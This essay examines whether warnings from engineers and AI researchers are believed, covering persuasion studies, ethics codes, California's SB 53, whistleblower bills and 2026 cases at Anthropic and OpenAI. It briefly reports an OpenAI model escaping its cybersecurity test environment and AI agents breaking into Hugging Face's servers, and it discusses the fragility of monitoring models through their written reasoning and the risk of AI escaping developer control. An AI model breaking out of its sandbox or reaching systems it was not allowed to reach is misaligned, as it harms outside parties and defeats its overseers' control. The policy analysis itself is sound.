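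The effect also depends on the audience. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message from a likable or an unlikable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the person's likability didn't affect how persuaded they were. Likability had more influence on students who expected to discuss something else. Likability isn't a credential, but the result suggests a licence might impress a casual newspaper reader more than a manager who has to make the decision.

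In two experiments, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978, *The persuasive effects of source credibility*) found that a highly credible speaker was more persuasive than a less credible one under some conditions, equally persuasive under others, and less persuasive under still others. The result seemed to depend partly on what listeners already thought about the subject. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a licence makes every warning more persuasive by the same amount.

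### Speaking against one's own interest

People expect engineers inside a company to defend it, which gives these engineers an advantage over outside critics. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken to test how such expectations affect persuasion.

The subjects read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict environmental measures. Some subjects learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. His audience also varied, and was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

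When the lawyer had an environmental background, subjects thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they doubted that he meant it. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he said something unexpected. If neither his background nor his audience could explain the speech, they apparently concluded that the facts must have led him to it.

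Other experiments found similar effects. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes one from 1966 in which even a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. But Wood notes that the effect didn't always appear. In a 1968 study, speakers who said what people expected of them lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers the audience knew nothing about.

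On this evidence, an engineer who warns about her own company's product should be more persuasive than a campaigner who makes the same claim. Similarly, support from an engineers' society might persuade people less than support from a body they expect to side with manufacturers. The OceanGate letter partly had this advantage, because its signers included executives of other submersible companies, who might have been expected to dislike extra regulation. But their companies also competed with OceanGate, which gave Rush an excuse to discount the letter.

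Boisjoly had this advantage too, since he was an employee telling his managers something they plainly didn't want to hear, but he failed to persuade them. One reason for the difference may be that the subjects in the mayoral experiment started out neutral and had no stake in the river. Wood cites a theory that people hardly change their minds when a message is far from what they already believe, and by that point in the evening Thiokol's managers were looking for reasons to launch.

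### The cost of speaking

A person who risks prison or her career to give a warning seems more likely to mean it. In *National Security Whistleblowing* (2018), the political scientist Michael Joseph argued that when outsiders can't verify a claim, harsh punishment encourages honest whistleblowing because it deters people with little or nothing to report. To test this, he planned to tell some American adults about leakers who had gone to prison and others about leakers who had escaped punishment, then ask them all what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth. The registered plan contains no results.

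If Joseph is right, protecting dissenters makes each warning a little less believable, because engineers risk less by giving it. But he also recognised that harsh punishment may silence people who have seen real abuses. Suppose fear of dismissal meant that the lift company's engineers warned with probability 0.3 if a fault were real and only 0.05 if it were not. A warning would then raise the inspector's estimate of the chance of a fault to 40%, but he would never hear about 70 of the 100 faulty brakes.

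That would be a bad way to make warnings credible when the claims can be checked. Joseph was writing about secrets, which are very hard for the public to check, but an inspector can have a brake tested, so he doesn't need the engineer to ruin herself to show she is serious.

### Trust in engineers in general

According to Gallup's *Honesty and Ethics* (2024), 60% of Americans rated engineers' honesty and ethical standards as high or very high in December 2023, and only 4% rated them as low or very low. The share giving a high or very high rating had been 62% in 2009 and 70% in 2012. In 2023, 12% gave that rating to business executives, who are often the people overruling engineers (Gallup, 2024).

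Gallup left engineers out of its December 2024 survey on honesty and ethics, and its 2023 list had no entry for scientists or technology workers. The closest occupation to scientists was college teachers, at 42%. In the results published in January 2026, nurses scored highest, at 75%, and doctors scored 57%, according to EMARKETER's *Healthcare professionals top Gallup's honesty and ethics poll amid broader industry frustrations*. Members of Congress, who might have to act on a warning, scored 7%, according to Gallup. The average for 11 professions Gallup asks about regularly, which don't include engineering, fell to a record low of 29% (The Washington Times, 2026).

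These surveys are a poor guide to whether people will believe a dissenting engineer. Gallup asks about honesty and ethics, but a manager can think an engineer is honest and still believe her test rig was faulty. The people who disagree with her are often engineers too, as they were at Thiokol, so trust in the occupation helps them just as much, and perhaps more. If an inspector trusts engineers, and nine of the ten who worked on a brake tell him it is safe, he has a reason to doubt the tenth.

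### Experiments on whistleblowers

A few experiments have looked at whistleblowers directly. In *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020), investigators who read simulated online exchanges with a whistleblower found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than those who gave their names. This is a problem for engineers who hide their identity to protect their jobs, like the ones writing for Strong Towns under a pen name. An engineering society that knew an engineer's name and had checked her evidence might be able to vouch for her without revealing who she was, which would give her some protection with less loss of credibility.

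*Public Perceptions of Whistleblowing* (Heumann, Friedes and colleagues, 2016) combined a statewide poll with a laboratory experiment and found that people thought less of an employee's motives when the employee stood to gain personally. People may therefore take an engineer's warning for revenge or a legal tactic if she waits until her company has fired her. A society that wants to help her credibility should probably record and check her concerns while she still has her job, but IEEE's three major cases all began after the engineers were dismissed.

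Political loyalties can also affect who believes a whistleblower. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* tested a news story that cited either a whistleblower or an official. In its preliminary findings, conservatives trusted the whistleblower more and liberals trusted the official more. This may have had more to do with attitudes to the government of the day, which an engineer has little control over, than with whistleblowers themselves.

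None of these experiments varied whether the whistleblower had a licence or a society's support, and no other experiment appears to have done so. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give all participants the same engineer's warning about a lift brake, then tell some that she was licensed, others that a society had tested the brake and agreed with her, and others that the society supports any member in a dispute with an employer. If people reason as Goldman thinks they should, the independent test would raise their estimate of the danger and the automatic support would leave it unchanged. But any respectable name might impress them, in which case a society could make a warning more believable without making it more likely to be true.

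## What do AI researchers have in place of a profession?

AI researchers who belong to a computing society have a written duty to report danger, much as engineers do, but they have little of the other support that engineers have. They have no licence to cite or withhold, and no society is known to have defended an AI insider against an employer. No AI dissenter has become a well-known example through awards or teaching, as Roger Boisjoly did in engineering. Researchers who object have turned instead to colleagues, outside evaluators, charities and, since 2025, new laws.

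### Three codes

The main society for computing is the Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM. In its current code, ACM (2018) tells computing professionals to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided" reports can themselves do harm, so professionals should first assess the situation carefully.

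The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a modified version of this code in January 2019, with "AI professional" in place of "computing professional". Under it, AI professionals should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. In a launch meeting, a researcher could quote its rule that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it.

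Both codes go further than IEEE's, which requires members to disclose dangers promptly but doesn't cover what to do if a manager ignores the warning. They are still vaguer than the National Society of Professional Engineers' code, because "may be necessary" is weaker than that code's instruction to notify the authorities. Neither of the two names an authority or explains how long to wait.

ACM and AAAI handle confidentiality better than the engineers' society does. Their members may disclose confidential information to appropriate authorities if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Danger alone is not a listed ground, but a researcher could argue that releasing a system likely to hurt people breaks the code's rule about avoiding harm, which would make her test results evidence of a violation. That reading is reasonable, but it might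 not help her if her employer sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

All three societies can enforce their codes only against members. AAAI hopes to guide "anyone who uses AI technology in an impactful way", but its harshest penalty is to expel a member. An AI researcher who trained as a physicist and never joined a computing society has no duty under any of these codes. Neither does a contractor who tests models or a chief executive who decides when to release them, unless they are members.

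The 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedures covers complaints against members. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and a contested penalty normally needs the votes of three-quarters of the society's council. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision of ACM's ethics code, said the society had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but that "it didn't happen a lot".

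The procedures contain nothing about defending a member against an employer. They forbid members to retaliate against people who report violations of the code in good faith, so a researcher could complain about a manager who retaliated, if the manager belongs to ACM. But ACM may decline any complaint about a dispute in which another organisation has a greater interest, and a dispute inside an AI company would fit that description.

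IEEE once supported Virginia Edgerton in a dispute involving her work on a police computer system, but its 2005 rule now keeps its ethics committee out of such disputes. There seems to be no public record of IEEE, ACM or AAAI using its ethics code to defend an AI insider.

### Does reading the code change what developers do?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Only 39 of the professionals knew before the study that ACM had a code of ethics.

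Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

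Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. Among professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

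The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, the share choosing a given action differed by about 12 percentage points between people who had seen the code and people who hadn't, among both students and professionals. In groups this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, but a real effect that large could also easily go undetected.

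The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to behave well. No participant had a manager pressing for the wrong answer. A dissenter needs a code largely to show to other people, and the study did not test whether seeing the code makes a manager more willing to listen.

McNamara and colleagues adapted an earlier study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, which also found no significant effect. But several experiments in other fields have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they have a code. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the ACM experiment, with AI researchers or anyone else.

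One finding supports teaching cases as well as ethics codes. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen story was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were. Students who follow the news may be more conscientious, so this doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind. But Volkswagen would still make a good lesson for programmers, because its software engineers objected to management but did not take their objections to the authorities.

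### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to principles of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that such principles would achieve much less in AI than in medicine, because AI developers lacked four things that doctors have. His argument has held up well for individual researchers but less well for the companies that employ them.

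**Common aims and duties.** Doctors share the aim of helping their patients and have legal duties to them. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. This is still largely true for individual developers in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI firms a duty of care, but that duty would apply to the firms rather than to the people who work in them.

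Medicine is a rather high standard for AI researchers, who have no patient to serve. Engineers have no patient either, but they came to accept a shared duty to the public. ACM and AAAI members have already accepted a similar duty on paper, so AI researchers could have a common aim without a patient.

**A professional history.** Medicine learned many of its rules from scandals. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. Mittelstadt thought no comparable event had turned AI developers' vague obligations into specific duties. He also thought they would find it harder to learn from their mistakes, since they may never see whom a system harms and can rarely trace the harm to one person's decision.

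AI has since had its own incidents. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its cybersecurity test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But AAAI's published code still dates from January 2019. Legislators and companies, rather than researchers' own societies, have written most of the newer rules.

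Hospitals have proven methods, such as ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies, that help a doctor get from "do no harm" to a decision about a particular patient. AI developers had few such methods in 2019, but this is probably where most has changed. The largest developers now publish safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A researcher can now object that a model has crossed a threshold the company set in advance, which is easier to defend than an objection that the release feels wrong.

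The companies choose their own thresholds, and there is little evidence yet on how well the frameworks prevent harm.

Unlike doctors, who can lose their licence to practise, AI developers risk losing at most their membership of a professional society. Mittelstadt cites research finding that ethics codes had no discernible effect on behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, but the United States has no such licence.

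Companies have become somewhat more accountable. Under a 2025 California law, a large AI developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its published safety framework. A dissenter can therefore warn her managers that a release may cost the company money. But she can't tell them, as a licensed engineer could, that approving it would end her own career. She also has no signature to withhold, because the law doesn't require any individual to sign off on a new model.

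### Evaluators, colleagues and prizes

Outside evaluators are the closest thing AI researchers have to the independent panel that could test the lift engineer's brakes. They test AI models for dangerous abilities, and their findings may support or contradict a worried employee. California requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, and to summarise the evaluators' role when they release a model. The law doesn't require developers to use any, so a company can avoid an unwelcome second opinion by leaving outside evaluators out.

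California has begun to set standards for auditors. One law creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and another requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to have an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent checks compulsory. On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

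Colleagues can help by objecting together, because a company can't replace a whole department as easily as it can dismiss one dissenter. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract that its employees had protested against, and Mittelstadt saw some cause for hope in such protests. Organisers are not always protected, however. In 2019 people who had organised a walkout at Google said the company had demoted or sidelined them.

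Petitions work best when the dispute is about what a company ought to do. If 3,000 employees don't want to build weapons, their number matters in itself. But when employees sign a warning that a model is dangerous, an outsider needs to know how many of them examined the evidence. If five people tested the model and another 2,995 signed out of loyalty, the additional signatures add almost nothing to the evidence, though they may still protect the five from retaliation.

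Charities have taken over some of the work that IEEE gave up when it closed its ethics hotline. Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network offer legal and practical help to insiders from many industries. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded by Karl Koch, focuses on AI companies. Insiders can approach these groups while still employed, and don't need to belong to a society or hold a particular degree. But a charity that helps an insider isn't necessarily vouching for her technical judgement.

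Prizes have so far done little for AI dissenters. AI researchers are eligible for the two awards given to Boisjoly and the BART engineers. AAAI lists about a dozen honours of its own, for things like research papers, teaching and service, but none is obviously for warning about a danger.

Prizes for research may be more useful, because a winner can lend support to people who haven't won one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, both endorsed a letter that AI company employees published in June 2024. A listener could take their support as good evidence that the employees' worries were technically respectable, but it was weaker evidence about any particular unreleased model, which they may not have seen.

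### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the story.

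The signers' main legal argument was roughly this.

1. AI companies have information about the dangers of their systems that outsiders lack, and only weak obligations to share it.
2. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
3. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the companies that may be ignoring the problem.
4. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't solve this, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

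The fourth step is the most important. Paul Lorenz could rely on the law against lying to the government. But an AI researcher in 2024 who thought a model might help someone make a biological weapon had no obvious equivalent, because releasing the model would probably have been legal.

The step is slightly too broad as a description of American law. New York already protected workers who reported a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger threatened only one person. But most states, including California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, protected only reports of illegal acts.

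The letter asked companies to make four commitments. Companies would not forbid or punish criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would let employees discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

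The last request resembles Richard De George's view that engineers should exhaust internal channels before they go public. The independent organisation would check a warning so that the public didn't have to judge it, which is one thing an engineering society could do. But these were requests to employers, and a company that grants a right can later withdraw it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (enacted text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer counts as large, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

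In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list may have grown since. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

The law protects two groups of workers against retaliation.

- Any *employee* may report what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself.
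- A *covered employee*, one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

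Suppose a large developer is about to release a model, and three people who work there think it could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. One runs the company's tests for chemical weapons. She is almost certainly a covered employee, so she can report the danger to the state's attorney general. The second works on billing and saw the test results by chance. She is probably protected only if she has reason to think the company broke the law, for instance by skipping a test that its published framework promised. The law doesn't protect the third, a contractor hired to look for weaknesses in the model, even if she discovered the problem.

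As the billing worker's position shows, SB 53 partly addresses the letter's concerns. Large developers must write a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking those commitments is now illegal, and any employee may report a violation. But each company writes its own framework and can make it less demanding, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out serious dangers. It excludes a chatbot that seemed likely to encourage a hundred vulnerable people to kill themselves over a year, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. It also excludes a large cyberattack that a person directed, because the model would not be acting without human oversight. If an employee expected a model to cause 40 deaths, the danger would fall below the threshold, though she could hardly be expected to predict the number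 so precisely.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. Limiting the wider protection to people who work on safety has some merit, since they are the most likely to understand the danger and to be believed. But other employees sometimes see things the safety team doesn't, and an employee who is unsure whether she is covered may keep quiet.

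SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who reports through it monthly updates and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A similar channel might have helped Boisjoly in 1985, when his warnings about the O-rings were moving slowly through Thiokol.

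A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer, which would have helped the BART engineers. But the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

It is also unclear what happens after a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The attorney general may pass reports to other authorities, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. An employee who gives the same information to a newspaper is not using a channel that the law protects.

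SB 53 remains in force, but Congress may override it. A House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Stan reports that the Senate draft would override them too. Neither draft seems to have become law. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

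### The federal bills and the EU rules

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees across the United States who report violations of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right, and employers could not force them into private arbitration over a dispute.

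This would cover far more dangers than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover the billing worker, who would no longer have to identify a law that had been broken. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August 2026. The defence bill is the most promising route because Congress passes one every year, usually in December.

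The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including employees, contractors, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, so it would protect an insider's husband who works at the same company, which SB 53 would not. The EU's AI Act was due to extend the directive to reports of breaches of the act from 2 August 2026.

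| Rules | Which workers | Which dangers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | In force |
| SB 53's wider protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, even if legal | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Bill |
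| Defence bill amendment | AI employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the bill | Proposed in June 2026 |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Due to apply from August 2026 |

The EU rules are narrower than the federal bill in one respect, because they protect only reports of breaches, not reports of danger as such. This matters less than it would in most of the United States, since the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can usually describe it as a breach. The directive also protects some people who go public, mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Neither the ACM code nor SB 53 gives AI insiders that assurance.

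## Are AI insiders believed less because they lack a profession?

AI insiders probably aren't believed much less because they lack a profession, though the evidence is thin. A researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 had no licence, yet members of Congress took up his warning within a day or two. A licence would have answered few of his critics' objections. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later had to defend their conduct in public as well as losing their jobs, but OpenAI's public statements did not dispute their views about the danger.

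### What would count as a deficit

Suppose two people know the same things about an AI system and offer the same evidence that it is dangerous, but only one of them belongs to an organised profession. If the missing profession matters, listeners will believe the other person less. The credibility deficit is the difference:

deficit = share who believe the warning with professional backing − share who believe the same warning without it

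Strictly, the claim is that AI insiders are believed less than members of a profession who have the same evidence, because they lack the standing that comes with a licence, a membership or a code. Losing the chance of an independent inquiry may matter more, but that is a loss of evidence rather than standing.

The claim would gain support if the same warning persuaded more people when a licensed person gave it, or if critics dismissed AI insiders as unqualified. It would lose support if the licence made no difference, or if the critics' objections applied equally well to licensed engineers. Even if most people believed AI insiders, the claim could still be true, because a warning that convinces 60% of people might have convinced 75% if the person giving it had belonged to a profession.

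One reason to expect the deficit to be small is that no AI researcher has a licence to practise AI research, so the lack of one doesn't help a listener tell a careful researcher from a careless one. A missing licence counts against a bridge designer because most competent bridge designers have one.

Suppose 100 AI researchers each give a warning, 40 of the warnings are sound, and a senator who can't tell which are sound gives each a 40% chance. Then suppose a licence exists and 50 of the researchers hold it, including 30 of those with sound warnings. The senator should give a licensed researcher's warning a 60% chance and an unlicensed one's a 20% chance, so the average is still 40%. Without licensing, the senator underrates the more reliable researchers and overrates the less reliable ones, but does not underrate AI researchers as a group. This assumes that the senator reasons well. Any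 official title may impress real listeners, in which case the whole group would gain from having one.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares in the company, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

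Coxon's position as an insider supported some of his claims better than others. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An insider is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, and two of Coxon's colleagues backed him up under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, wrote that he and others really did believe this, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Coxon also said that the companies cared more about winning than about safety. He had seen this from the inside too, but the claim involves more judgement.

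Whether AI will kill everyone is a much harder question. Working at Anthropic gave Coxon relevant knowledge, but he was making a forecast about systems nobody had built yet. A licence would not have helped anyone much in judging the quality of that forecast.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, quickly called for urgent action, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders seems to have treated Coxon's job as evidence of expertise, much as he might have treated a professional credential.

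In October, within a month of resigning, Coxon also testified to the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also agreed to send representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Boisjoly got a hearing as quickly, but only after the Challenger disaster had killed seven people; he testified within a month of it.

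But a politician may respond to a post without being convinced by it if 100 million people have seen it and an election is two months away. Solender found little sign that Republican leaders in the House thought the matter pressing, and a senior Democrat, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Some of the response also had earlier causes. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, but Thune had been working on it since at least July.

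### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was its technical contact.

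On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety and oversight bodies. Their defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* begins with their careers. Korbak had a doctorate on aligning language models and had worked at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. An engineer might have mentioned a licence, but these work histories are probably more informative because the jobs were in the specialism at issue.

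They then say that they acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within its "working norms of the time". These take the place of a code of ethics, but they are weaker support in a dispute with OpenAI, because the company has a large say in what its mission requires and can change its working norms without asking anyone. The three make much the same complaint when they write that conduct that was normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next.

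They cite no professional code and no engineering or computing society, which may have been sensible. An engineer usually needs a code to justify doing something her employer has forbidden, but the three argued that they had done nothing forbidden. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. If they had appealed to a higher duty to the public, readers might have concluded that they had broken the rules and wanted an excuse.

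OpenAI gave a very different account. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

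This account deserves to be taken seriously, because a company investigating a break-in has good reason to control who sends what to whom, and an employer may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. Safety researchers also aren't entitled to read an executive's email just because of their role. Wang acknowledged opening a sensitive message, but said she did so by accident, told the executive within minutes and had already asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove her access.

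But OpenAI did not say which policies the three had broken or how. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. The letter also describes rumours about a shared memo that, according to the three, OpenAI had never raised with them. If the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, they are less likely to have been clear, and Korbak can be less sure that he complied with them. OpenAI may, however, have had other policies in mind.

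The public record does not settle who was right. Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, a claim about the company's motives that OpenAI denies. The BART engineers faced a similar difficulty because BART gave them no written reasons, but two members of their state society then looked into what they had said about the trains. It is unclear whether ACM, IEEE or another professional society commented on Coxon's resignation or the OpenAI dismissals.

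Whether people believed the three about AI is almost a separate question. Their main technical worry was that researchers are losing the ability to monitor advanced models by reading the models' written reasoning. They quoted a colleague they called Jakub, apparently OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had described this ability as "fragile" and getting worse. A professional society could hardly have supported that worry better than a senior scientist at the company that had fired them.

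### What pollsters asked

Politico's poll is the most useful here of several on Americans' views of AI that autumn. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, the week after Coxon resigned, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17% of respondents called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

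The pollsters also asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of the respondents thought the leaders believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, intended to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the people who see the warnings as a "marketing stunt" as a loud minority.

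This is the closest any of these polls came to asking whether people believe AI insiders, but the question was only about whether company leaders, who have products to sell, were sincere. Someone can think that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere and also wrong. Even if the question did measure trust in insiders, their lack of a profession could have lowered that trust by anything from nothing to about fifty points, because nobody knows how many of the other half of respondents would have changed their minds if the same people had been licensed.

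Other polls suggest that people can believe a warning from someone they don't trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that only 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Yet in another survey, reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, but the results also fit the research on persuasion, in which speakers gained credibility by saying the opposite of what listeners expected from someone in their position. If that explains the results, a reputation for honesty, which a profession can offer, matters less when the speaker is admitting something awkward.

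No pollster seems to have asked whether people believe researchers who leave AI companies and warn about those companies. In November the polling firm YouGov was still asking about their leaders: "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026)).

Most other questions were about the technology itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Coxon and his colleagues mainly warned about AI escaping human control, so many people who fear AI may not share that fear.

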